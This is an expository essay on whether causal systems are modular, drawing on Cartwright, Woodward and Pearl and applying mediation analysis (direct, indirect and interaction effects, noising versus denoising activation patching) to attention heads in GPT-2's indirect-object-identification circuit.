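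Cartwright's doctoral students offered the next diagnosis, that people turn a good account of the purpose of causal concepts into a condition for causation. Hausman argues that we need causal knowledge because we act on the world as well as observe it. Cartwright replies that modularity is unnecessary for this purpose too. Someone who wants to change *Y* by changing *U* needs to know *bc* + *d*, whether or not *d* is zero.

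Cartwright herself attributes the belief in modularity to wishful thinking. Modular systems make experiments, statistical inference and counterfactuals easier to handle, so people hope that all systems are modular. None of these diagnoses shows that modularity ever fails, since a convenient belief can be true. They only weaken the case for assuming modularity without evidence, and most of the direct argument against it rests on the machine examples.

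### What causal equations have to tell us

Cartwright rejects Pearl's argument, described in the previous section, that counterfactuals need modularity. She answers that any rule that always gives a definite verdict would make counterfactuals unambiguous. In the barometer example, we could adopt the rule that imagining a different reading means imagining a different pressure. Under that rule, if the reading had been different, the weather would have been different too. This is a sensible thing to say for some purposes, such as forecasting.

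The rule would be useless for finding out whether the barometer causes storms, and Pearl could say that his own rule is better because it gets causal claims right. Cartwright responds that a method that works in modular systems need not work in others. This is a fair reply to the claim that causation requires modularity, but it leaves open how to evaluate causal counterfactuals in a system that is not modular.

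Cartwright and Woodward also disagree about how much information a causal equation must include. Cartwright (2002), in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two*, holds that it should specify the causes of an effect and the form of the law connecting them, and that what would happen if the law itself changed is a separate matter. Woodward replies that this gives us no independent account of what makes an equation causal. He also points out that experimenters learn how a complex system works by disrupting some parts and watching the rest, and asks how this could succeed if claims about one part had no implications for its behaviour when other parts change.

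Cartwright's answer, printed after Woodward's chapter, includes a theorem that, for linear systems satisfying certain axioms, an equation is causally correct if it continues to hold under interventions on the variables on its right-hand side. She says that this result depends on the structure of such systems and not on any particular meaning of "cause". But modularity, she writes, has "nothing to do with causality or with real manipulability". She argues that it is too strong a condition for causation and does not guarantee that a law will survive what we plan to do. In Haavelmo's car example, to which she returns, a driver who relies on the effect of the pedal needs to know that it will hold under the planned action, but does not need to know whether every other law could change separately.

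Hausman and Woodward (2004) restated and repaired the causal Markov argument. Beyond that, they questioned only Cartwright's claim that the Markov condition typically fails when a chance process also produces by-products. In *From metaphysics to method*, Cartwright (2006) objected that their premise is about whether a relation that passes a certain test is causal, and does not require that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

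### The objection applied to a transformer

Cartwright's examples are machines and experiments, so applying her argument to neural networks extends it. An experimenter can overwrite the output of one attention head during a forward pass and leave every other operation unchanged. Separate changeability therefore holds for activations in the strong, practical sense, and researchers rely on it whenever they patch or ablate a component.

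A network in ordinary use is not epistemically convenient, because the prompt determines every activation and no head has a cause of its own. In Cartwright's notation, the *U* for each head is always zero, and the undisturbed network resembles the intact toaster. An experimenter can supply the missing *U* with software that adds a term to an activation or replaces it. A user who has only a chat window can change only the prompt, which generally changes activations throughout the network, much as opening Cartwright's sealed device affects every step inside. The heads have the same effects on the output for this user as for the experimenter, which supports Cartwright's view that what causes what does not depend on who is able to intervene.

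Weights are more like the geometry of the carburettor. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and to compute their logits at the output. The entry for "Mary" therefore affects how the network reads the name and how strongly it predicts it. A one-number network shows what follows. Let *w* be the shared weight, and let

input = *w*
hidden state = 3 × input
logit = *w* × hidden state

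With *w* = 2, the hidden state is 6 and the logit is 12. Suppose we raise *w* to 3 to strengthen only the output step. The logit would be 3 × 6 = 18 if the hidden state stayed at 6, but the hidden state also rises to 9, so the logit becomes 27. As long as the two steps share the weight, no edit to it can change only one of them. Similarly, an attention head applies the same weights at every position in the text, so editing them to change what the head does at "Mary" can also change what it does at "store".

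Unlike the carburettor, the matrix can be duplicated so that its two uses are separate. The engineer can store one copy for the input and one for the output, then edit either copy alone. Until an edit is made, the network computes exactly what it did before. Woodward could take this as a software version of unbolting the rack. Cartwright could answer that a network with two matrices is a different design. In one respect it is, because further training would normally make the two copies differ, whereas in the original network every update applies to both uses.

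Woodward offers another option in his discussion of neurons that seem to serve two functions, such as performing an action and perceiving the same action in others. If both functions used exactly the same structure, we might say that a single mechanism performs two tasks. By that standard, the shared matrix is one part of the network with two uses. The better description depends on which changes an explanation has to cover. The sharing matters to anyone who edits or retrains the weights, but not to an experimenter who only overwrites activations.

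### Causation without modularity

The 2001 paper became a chapter of Cartwright's book *Hunting Causes and Using Them*. Pearl reviewed the book in *Nancy Cartwright on Hunting Causes* (2010), and Cartwright replied in *Reply To Steel And Pearl* (2010). Part of their exchange concerned causal pluralism, the view that there are many kinds of causal relation that share no important feature. Pearl continued the exchange in May 2010 with *An Open Letter from Judea Pearl to Nancy Cartwright concerning “Causal Pluralism”*, in which he wrote that he had difficulty understanding the view.

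Cartwright uses pluralism to explain why modularity can be useful without being universal. In modular systems, we can ask what an intervention on one variable would do and get a clear answer. This is a good causal question, but other systems call for different ones. Woodward prefers to explain the diversity by differences in the form of the laws. One force may weaken with the square of distance and another with the fifth power, but we can use both laws to predict how the force would change if someone changed the distance.

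Woodward nonetheless no longer requires modularity to hold without exception. He suggests that it may be a default assumption, reliable in many of the situations where people reason about causes. The visual system similarly assumes that light comes from above, which is usually true but sometimes produces illusions. He borrows this comparison from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who had applied it to the causal Markov condition. Woodward also points out that a few counterexamples, even if we accept them, do not show that modularity *generally* fails, as the full title of Cartwright's paper asserts. Showing this would take evidence about how common such systems are, which the toaster and carburettor examples do not provide.

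Cartwright's more modest conclusion, that a component can be a cause even where modularity fails, is well supported. The lever moves the rack of an intact toaster whether or not anything else could move it, and the shape of the carburettor does not stop the airflow from affecting the fuel. Similarly, if changing one attention head also altered the law governing another, the first head could still be a cause of the output. But the resulting change in the output would combine that head's effect with the effect of the altered law.

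## Fixed equations and changing causal roles

In a trained transformer, changing one attention head's output does not change the function another head applies to the residual stream, because that function depends on the head's weights, and overwriting an activation does not change them. But changing one head's output can change how much another head contributes to the answer. Whether a transformer counts as modular therefore depends on whether modularity requires heads to keep the same function or the same contribution.

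### What an intervention leaves fixed

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definition of an intervention, which replaces only the equations of the variables it sets. By this definition, a component still computes the same function of its inputs when an intervention sets only other components.

Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, discusses a hypothetical gene network in which knocking out one gene reorganizes the whole network, adding and removing links between genes that the experimenter did not touch. Woodward counts this as a real failure of modularity. Something similar could happen in a transformer that kept training after an ablation, because the updates would change the weights of the remaining heads, but it can't happen within a forward pass with frozen weights.

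A component's contribution can change all the same. Consider a network with an input *x*, two components *c* and *r*, and an output *Y*:

*c* = *x*
*r* = 1 − *c*
*Y* = *c* + *r*

When *x* is 1, *c* writes 1, *r* writes 0, and *Y* is 1. If an experimenter ablates *c* by setting it to 0, *r* writes 1 and *Y* is still 1. *r* now contributes all of the output instead of none of it, but the equations *r* = 1 − *c* and *Y* = *c* + *r* still hold.

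*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes neurons and other small units of real language models in much the same terms. For most of the downstream units tested, the unit's contribution is roughly a constant plus a fixed coefficient times the strength of an earlier unit's signal. For *r* above, the constant is 1 and the coefficient is −1. Weakening the earlier signal changes the contribution but not the coefficient.

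A component's effect can also change while its output stays the same, when whatever reads that output changes state. If *Y* = *c* × *r* and *r* always outputs 2, then *r* contributes 2 to *Y* when *c* is 1 and nothing when *c* is 0.

### The argument from ablation

Such changes might seem to show that transformers contain no mechanisms in Woodward's interventionist sense. Woodward requires the parts of a mechanism to be modular, and heads seem to fail this requirement because ablating one changes what another contributes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes cases in which removing a primary component activates a previously dormant backup.

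The argument uses "modular" in two senses. Woodward's condition requires that each generalization governing a part can change without the others changing, whereas the ablation results are about the parts' contributions. In the small network above, ablating *c* changes the contribution of *r*, but the only equation it changes is the one for *c*, so the conclusion does not follow.

Woodward warns against this misreading, using a needlessly complicated Rube Goldberg machine in which turning the handle of a toy cash register eventually turns the page of a book. At one step, a falling golf ball pulls a string that releases a toy bus, which rolls down a ramp and knocks a rubber ball off a platform. If someone cuts the string, the bus stays where it is and the page does not turn. But if they then push the bus down the ramp by hand, the rest of the machine works as before. Cutting the string changes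 the output of every later part without changing how any of them works.

Modularity in this sense also allows interactions, as in *Z* = *XY*. If it did not, biology would have very few mechanistic explanations, a conclusion Woodward calls "far too quick".

The argument would work with the added premise that explanations of transformers cite the roles of components rather than the functions their weights compute. This premise is plausible, since a complete list of the network's equations would explain little to a person. Interpretability researchers add claims such as "this head raises the score of the right name". An explanation made of such claims is modular only if they stay true when other heads change.

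With this premise the argument works, but it counts only against describing the network in terms of roles measured in one state. Some other description could still be modular. Woodward treats modularity as a feature of representations. He suggests that a description of the brain in terms of "cognitive judgement" and "emotion" might be highly non-modular, while one in terms of individual neurons is more modular. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that heads and neurons often fail to match functionally meaningful roles, and they doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. On that view, evidence that heads are not modular may be a reason to look for other parts.

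The argument also does not count against accounts of mechanism that do not require modularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists three definitions as the most commonly cited, and one of them requires only entities and activities organized so that they produce regular changes.

### What a role is

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gives the standard philosophical account of the roles of parts. On this account, a part has a function in a system only relative to an explanation of something the system can do. The function of *x* in a system is to do φ if *x* can do φ there and the explanation appeals to that capacity. For example, a worker on an assembly line can do many things, but their function on the line is the task we mention when we explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, the worker may have a function with respect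 to one and none with respect to another.

This explains how GPT-2's induction heads can have one function relative to continuing a repeated sequence and another relative to identifying the indirect object, although they compute the same thing in both cases.

A part can also lose a function without changing. Single-celled organisms that live in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, which expels excess water. Cummins suggests that if someone successfully moved these organisms to salt water, we would probably say that the vacuole had lost its function, because the organisms would no longer exercise the ability that the vacuole helps to explain.

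Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, finds an ambiguity in this account. A function could be the capacity that the explanation picks out, or it could be that capacity's place in the larger system. Craver calls "the heart contracts" an isolated description because it refers to nothing outside the heart. "The heart distributes oxygen to the body" is a contextual description, since the heart could not do this without blood, vessels and oxygen. Similarly, someone can know that spark plugs produce sparks without knowing what the sparks do in an engine.

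Descriptions of attention heads can be isolated or contextual. "This head copies the name it attends to" is isolated. "This head adds 0.5 to the logit difference" is contextual, because the figure depends on where earlier heads have directed its attention and on what later parts do with its output. Ablating another head can change the figure without changing the copying. The repaired argument is therefore much stronger against explanations that rely on contextual descriptions than against those that describe what each head does with a given input. Even an isolated description has limits, because an ablation may give the head inputs unlike any it normally receives.

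### Role invariance

To test whether a contextual description survives, we need to say exactly what has to stay the same. Take two possible outputs of component *r*, such as its average output *r*₀ and its output *r*₁ on the current prompt. When another component *c* has the value *v*, the effect of *r* on the output *Y* is

*E*(*v*) = *Y*(*c* = *v*, *r* = *r*₁) − *Y*(*c* = *v*, *r* = *r*₀)

Component *r* has role invariance with respect to *c* over a range of values if *E*(*v*) is the same for every *v* in that range.

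In this version the experimenter forces the output of *r*, so the test shows only whether the same output keeps the same effect. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) run this kind of test on the name movers of GPT-2 small in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. To include changes in what *r* writes, the experimenter can let *r* compute its own output from *c* = *v* instead of forcing it to *r*₁. The two versions can give different results. In the network where *r* = 1 − *c* and *Y* = *c* + *r*, forcing *r* from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to *Y*, so role invariance holds. When *r* computes its own output, its contribution compared with an output of 0 is 1 − *v*, which depends on *v*, so role invariance fails.

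Whether the forced version holds depends on how the two components combine to produce the output. The table shows the effect of forcing *r* from 0 to 1 under three rules for combining them.

| Rule | Effect of *r* when *c* = 0 | Effect of *r* when *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition: *Y* = 2*c* + 0.5*r* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Multiplication: *Y* = (1 + *c*) × 0.5*r* | 0.5 | 1 |
| Saturation: *Y* = *c* + 0.5*r*, but never more than 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

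An experimenter who measured *r* only with *c* at 0 would get 0.5 every time and could not tell the rules apart. Only addition keeps the role of *r* the same whatever the value of *c*. The converse is also true: if the effect of each setting of *r* is *g*(*r*) for every value of *c*, then *Y* must be a function of *c* alone plus *g*(*r*). Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that, under the same additivity condition, the interaction between a component and the rest of the model is zero.

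Every component in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream. But an attention head also multiplies what it reads at each position by an attention weight. If one earlier head affects where a later head attends and another affects what it reads there, their effects multiply. Attention weights also saturate, because none can exceed 1.

Role invariance can still hold over part of the range. Under the saturation rule in the table, the effect of *r* is 0.5 for every value of *c* from 0 to 0.5 and shrinks only above that. Woodward likewise allows a relation to be invariant over a limited range. Similarly, a head's effect might stay at 0.5 when an earlier head's output is replaced with its output on a similar prompt, but not when it is replaced with zeros. A claim of role invariance should therefore specify which changes it covers. It should also specify how much the effect may vary,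 because a trained network will rarely give exactly equal numbers.

### Why total effects are fragile

Patching a head and letting the rest of the network respond measures the head's total effect, which includes every route from the head to the output. Similarly, the coefficient in *Z* = 7*X* combines the direct influence of *X* with its influence through *Y*. In the network where *r* = 1 − *c*, the total effect of *c* is 0, because raising *c* by 1 adds 1 to the output directly and subtracts 1 through *r*. If an experimenter first fixes *r* at 0, raising *c* by 1 raises the output by 1. The total effect of 0 is therefore correct when an experimenter changes only *c* and lets *r* respond, but not once *r* has been replaced by a constant.

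Woodward gives a general reason to expect this. A causal chain is no more stable than its least stable link, so an overall relation usually breaks down more easily than its individual steps. In the Rube Goldberg machine, cutting one string breaks the connection between the handle and the page, although nearly every step still works. Total effects should be most fragile for early heads, because more of the network is downstream of them. An S-inhibition head in layer 7 of GPT-2 small can act through the heads of four later layers, while a head in layer 11 acts only through the last MLP layer, the final normalization and the unembedding.

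Holding all the other components fixed removes a component's indirect effects, but its direct effect can still depend on the values at which the others are held, unless effects add. In *Z* = *X* + 3*Y*, raising *X* by 1 always raises *Z* by 1, whereas in *Z* = *XY* it changes *Z* by *Y*.

### Does role invariance ask too much?

A defender of mechanisms could object that no interventionist ever required this. Woodward explicitly says that modularity does not require later parts to keep producing the same outputs, or effects to add up. Craver's paper suggests that complete role invariance would be evidence against a system being a mechanism. Following the philosopher William Wimsatt, Craver treats the absence of cooperation and inhibition among parts as one mark of a mere aggregate. A glass of gin is an aggregate because its volume is the sum of the volumes of its portions. The heart, kidneys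 and arteries affect one another's work, which is part of what makes the circulatory system a mechanism.

The objection is correct about what mechanisms are, since a circuit can be a mechanism without role invariance. But researchers also reuse a head's measured effect to make predictions, and this requires role invariance. Kadu and colleagues point out that circuit explanations are built from such measurements, and that anyone who uses a single-head result to predict the effect of a change elsewhere in the circuit assumes that the result still holds. A proposed mechanism can fit every single-head measurement and still give the wrong prediction when two heads change together.

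Woodward's own account gives this reply some support, because it requires a description of a mechanism to show how the overall output would vary if the parts changed. A list of heads with their measured effects can do this if the effects stay the same, or if the list comes with a rule for how they change. In the small network, the equations for *r* and *Y* provide such a rule, so someone who knows them can predict the result of any combination of ablations. Removing either *c* or *r* alone leaves *Y* at 1, so each single ablation has an effect of 0. Someone who knows only these two effects and adds them up would predict that removing both also does nothing, but *Y* falls to 0.

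## Direct, indirect and total effects, and the interaction between components

Ablating *c* alone has no effect in the small network because *c* influences the output both directly and through *r*, and the two effects cancel. Mediation analysis, a set of methods from statistics and epidemiology, separates a cause's effect into parts by route.

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which cause blood clots too. Its total effect depends on how many women taking it would otherwise become pregnant, which varies with marital status and other circumstances. Its direct effect is a stable biological relationship, so it is a better guide to what the pill will do in a different population.

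Splitting a total effect into direct and indirect parts is harder when the two routes depend on each other. Pearl imagines a drug that works only if the patient has also taken aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The *controlled* direct effect of the drug holds aspirin at a level the experimenter chooses, so the drug works if that level is one tablet and fails if it is zero. The *natural* direct effect holds aspirin at whatever this patient would take without the drug, which is none, so this effect is zero. To find the indirect effect, the experimenter withholds the drug and gives the patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, this effect is also zero. A treated patient still recovers, because the whole effect comes from taking the drug and aspirin together.

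Medical researchers also have trouble measuring these quantities. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that a trial that randomizes only the drug cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even if every patient spends one period on the drug and another off it. Transformers don't pose this difficulty, because an experimenter can run both prompts, save every activation and combine them in any way, and so compute each term in the split exactly. The experimenter must still decide where to assign the part of the effect that comes from the interaction.

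### Formulas for a network

Let *z* be a component's ordinary output, *z*′ its output after an intervention, and *M*(*z*) the outputs of all later components when the first component writes *z*. The three effects on the output *Y* are

total effect = *Y*(*z*′, *M*(*z*′)) − *Y*(*z*, *M*(*z*))
direct effect = *Y*(*z*′, *M*(*z*)) − *Y*(*z*, *M*(*z*))
indirect effect = *Y*(*z*, *M*(*z*′)) − *Y*(*z*, *M*(*z*))

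McGrath and colleagues define the total and direct effects this way. In their formula for the indirect effect, the later components take their values from a run on the second prompt. With any of these formulas, ablating a helpful component gives a negative number.

In the network where *r* = 1 − *c* and *Y* = *c* + *r*, lowering *c* from 1 to 0 has a direct effect of −1, an indirect effect of +1 and a total effect of 0, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total. They do not when *r* = *c* and *Y* = *c* × *r*, which has the same structure as the drug and the aspirin. In this second network, raising *c* from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1, but its direct and indirect effects are both 0. Lowering *c* from 1 to 0 has a total effect of −1, but its direct and indirect effects are both −1, which sum to −2. Pearl proves that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus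 the direct effect of the reverse change, which covers both networks. For raising *c* in the second network, this gives 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its direct effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

In these formulas, the component is the cause. Studies of activation patching often treat the switch from a corrupted prompt to a clean one as the cause and the component as a mediator, one of the things through which the prompt affects the output. The experiment is the same, but what McGrath and colleagues call the component's total effect becomes an indirect effect of the prompt, with its sign reversed.

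The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. For Pearl, it is the effect of changing the mediator while keeping the cause at its baseline, as when the patient gets aspirin without the drug. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, following Robins and Greenland, calls this the *pure* indirect effect, and uses "natural indirect effect" for the effect of changing the mediator while the cause is present. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl also adopted Robins and Greenland's definition of the "pure direct effect" and renamed it "natural". Vaidvanathan and colleagues use VanderWeele's terms, and "natural indirect effect" has VanderWeele's meaning from here on.

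### What activation patching measures

Let *a* be the clean prompt, *a*′ the corrupted prompt and *M* the component under study. Everything else that reaches the later layers is the component's bypass. Four runs cover the possible combinations:

| Run | Bypass | Component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | *Y*(*a*) |
| Noising | clean | corrupted | *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) |
| Denoising | corrupted | clean | *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) |
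| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | *Y*(*a*′) |

Denoising compares the last two rows. The difference is the pure indirect effect (PIE), because the component is the only thing that changes and the bypass stays at its corrupted value:

PIE = *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*′)

Noising compares the first two rows, which gives the natural indirect effect (NIE):

NIE = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′))

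Subtracting one from the other leaves the interaction (INT):

INT = NIE − PIE = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) − *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) + *Y*(*a*′)

So noising measures PIE + INT, while denoising measures PIE alone. The full effect of switching prompts, *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*′), is the sum of PIE, INT and the pure direct effect, which is the effect of switching only the bypass. Noising is the more common way to score components. For example, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component's causal importance as the clean output minus the patched output. Scores of this kind include the interaction as well as PIE.

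The derivation is simple arithmetic and would work for any function of two inputs. It is useful for studying role invariance because NIE and PIE are both effects of the same change in the same component, measured with the rest of the network in two different states. INT is the difference between the two effects, so an interaction of zero means that the component's role is the same in both states.

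This also shows that the term "pure" is too strong. The pure indirect effect leaves out whatever depends on the clean bypass, but it is still specific to the state that the corrupted prompt produces. If the experimenter swapped the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the pure and total indirect effects would swap and change sign, and the interaction would stay the same.

### A route around every component

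An interaction requires a bypass, meaning a path around the component, and the residual stream provides one for every component. Each component only adds its output to the stream, so information can reach later layers without passing through it, and those layers always receive the sum of its output and the bypass. For an attention head, the bypass includes the other heads in its layer.

In the theory of mediation, this arrangement contains a "recanting witness". The term comes from Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, whose 2005 result appears in *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014). A recanting witness is a variable that the cause influences and that has two routes to the outcome, one the investigator wants to include in the effect and one they want to exclude. To isolate the first route, the investigator would need the variable to have its new value on that route and its old value on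 the other. The residual stream just before a head's layer is a recanting witness because it feeds both the head and the bypass. In most studies of people, a recanting witness makes it impossible to estimate the effect from the data, but the effect can be isolated in a transformer because denoising supplies both values at once.

### AND and OR structures

Two small examples show how much the results of noising and denoising can differ. In each example, *A* is the component, *B* is its bypass, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

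| | *Y* = max(*A*, *B*) | *Y* = *A* × *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Noising *A* | 1 | 0 |
| Denoising *A* | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| **NIE** | 0 | 1 |
| **PIE** | 1 | 0 |
| **INT** | −1 | 1 |

The first rule is an OR gate, in which either input is enough. Noising *A* changes nothing because *B* still supplies a 1, so a researcher who only used noising would conclude that *A* has no effect. The second rule is an AND gate, so noising *A* changes the output, but denoising *A* alone does not restore it because the gate also needs *B*.

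Heimersheim and Nanda use such gates to explain why the two directions of patching differ. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. They suggest that AND structures arise in transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when components work in parallel, as backup heads do.

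They also warn that "sufficient" is easy to misread. In their made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words matter. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" corrupted. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean activation already contains the results of the earlier steps, which the neuron needs to produce that activation in the first place.

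### How large the interaction is

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt used the same template as its clean partner but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. The table shows the mean effect on the logit difference for some heads in the circuit, with their ranks among all 144.

| Head | Class | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
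|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

The best name mover, head 9.9, loses nearly nine-tenths of its effect when the rest of the network is in its clean state. Head 9.6 changes even more, from the second most helpful head in the model under denoising to one of the most harmful under noising. By contrast, the heads early in the circuit have almost no pure effect and a large interaction.

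The choice of corrupted prompt explains much of this. The clean output of a name mover already contains "Mary", so inserting it into any run raises the score of "Mary". The clean output of an induction head only helps later heads find the right name. Since the corrupted prompt normally contains neither "Mary" nor "John", the name movers have no "Mary" to copy, even with that help. A pure effect near zero therefore does not mean that the induction head is unimportant.

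These averages also combine very different cases. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared whole rankings using the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.513 for the "greater-than" task, where the model completes a phrase like "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated ones. The model and task were the same in both IOI cases, so the difference must come from the prompts. The correlation was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and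 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on the greater-than task.

Interactions are much rarer in artificial test models. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit and can check whether a method finds it. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr keeps each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so a component and its bypass seldom feed into the same nonlinear step. A method that does well on these models may still fail on trained models, where components interact.

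### Why similar prompts give small interactions

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction. Let *m* be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and *b* the change in its bypass, both as vectors. Then

INT = *m*ᵀ*Hb*
|INT| ≤ ‖*m*‖ × ‖*b*‖ × *K*

where *H* is the Hessian of the output, averaged over the region between the four runs. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the slope in one direction changes as one moves in another. *K* is the strongest curvature anywhere in that region. In words, the interaction can be no larger than the distance the component moves, times the distance the bypass moves, times the curvature of everything downstream.

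For example, let *Y* = *A* × *B*, where *K* is 1. If both inputs rise from 1 to 2, the pure effect of *A* is 1, its natural effect is 2 and the interaction is 1. If both rise from 1 to only 1.1, the pure effect is 0.1, the natural effect is 0.11 and the interaction is 0.01. Making the changes ten times smaller therefore makes the pure effect ten times smaller, the natural effect about 18 times smaller and the interaction a hundred times smaller.

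The interaction is zero if either change is zero. It is also zero in the additive case from the previous section, which includes any affine downstream computation (a constant plus fixed multiples of its inputs). Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activation of each of six IOI heads from its clean to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as expected when only *m* changes.

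Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied gender bias in GPT-2 and related models. For the ten heads of GPT-2 small with the largest indirect effects, the direct and indirect effects added up to approximately the total effect, although they noted that nothing guarantees this in a nonlinear model. Their prompts differed in a single pronoun, "she" or "he", so *m* and *b* were probably both small, which would help to explain why assuming no interaction caused little error.

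This explanation is incomplete, however, because the rank correlation was only 0.603 when Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared rankings on the gender bias task. Both findings can be true if the effects add up well for the strongest heads but the order of the many weak ones differs. Still, a close match between prompts is not enough to make the two rankings interchangeable.

### Removing the interaction, reporting it or measuring direct effects

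Ranking components by their pure effect avoids the interaction. For the IOI circuit, this puts the name movers first but leaves eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads outside the top 26. Ranking by the natural effect includes all nine, but the four backup heads that behave like name movers drop from between 4th and 12th place to between 15th and 128th. Choosing very similar prompts shrinks the interaction for both measures, but it tests role invariance over a narrower range and can hide parts of the circuit. With swapped names, for example, all four induction heads would fall outside the top 26 even by the natural effect.

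Another option is to measure only direct effects, which are easy to compute and add up across components if the final normalization is treated as fixed. McGrath and colleagues point out that every change in the logits ultimately comes from some component's direct effect. But direct effects alone miss components that contribute to the answer mainly or only through later components. A component can have a direct effect only if it writes at the position where the model makes its prediction. The IOI circuit's duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads all write at earlier words, so their direct effects on the answer are exactly zero. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

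Path patching recovers some of what this leaves out by changing a component's output only where one chosen later component reads it. The underlying idea is the path-specific effect in Pearl's paper, where some equations receive a variable's new value and others keep the old one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching because it can distinguish two structures that give the same results under ordinary patching. In one, *A* affects the output only through *B*. In the other, *A* affects the output directly, and *B* reads *A* and strengthens or weakens the result. Even with path patching, the effect of a path still depends on the state of everything else.

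The remaining option, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues prefer, is to report the interaction as a separate result. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that researchers should not dismiss it as a statistical nuisance. One of their examples is clownfish, which are all born male. One male in a group becomes female, and she can have offspring only with a male from the group. Males are needed both to supply the female and to mate with her, so the group's entire effect on offspring is interaction. In a medical example, acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus and eventually lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, so stopping the reflux still helps after the damage has begun. The size of the interaction distinguishes this case from one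 in which the damage is irreversible, such as infertility caused by radiation, where removing the cause after the damage would be too late.

Anyone who has done the noising run for a single component needs only one more run, the denoising run, to compute the interaction, because the clean and corrupted runs are the same for every component. Reporting the interaction seems the best default, since a large one means that the component's measured effect may not hold in another state of the network.

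The number does not show which other components are responsible. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore ablated heads in pairs and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head, each head mattered less once the other was gone, as in an AND gate. The negative name movers also have positive interactions with the rest of the network, but their interactions with the S-inhibition heads had the opposite sign. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm that negative name mover 10.7 does, from −1.25 to −0.62. Two heads whose INT has the same sign can thus interact differently with the same partner. The pairwise results also separate the backup heads into two kinds that their individual scores cannot distinguish. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small is still manageable,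 but the number of larger groups grows too fast to test them all, even in a model of this size.

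## Backup components and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by mean-ablating all three name movers in the IOI circuit at once. Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that do much the same thing, and the researchers wanted to check that they had not missed any name movers. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, a drop of less than 0.2 from its normal 3.56.

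Path patching in the damaged network showed that the main contributors to the remaining score were several heads that had contributed only slightly in the intact network. Of the negative name movers, 11.10 lowered the score less than before, and 10.7 now raised it. Wang and colleagues used the term "backup name movers" for the eight heads that did not already belong to a class and whose direct effect after the ablation exceeded 2%. They describe this choice as arbitrary and report that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

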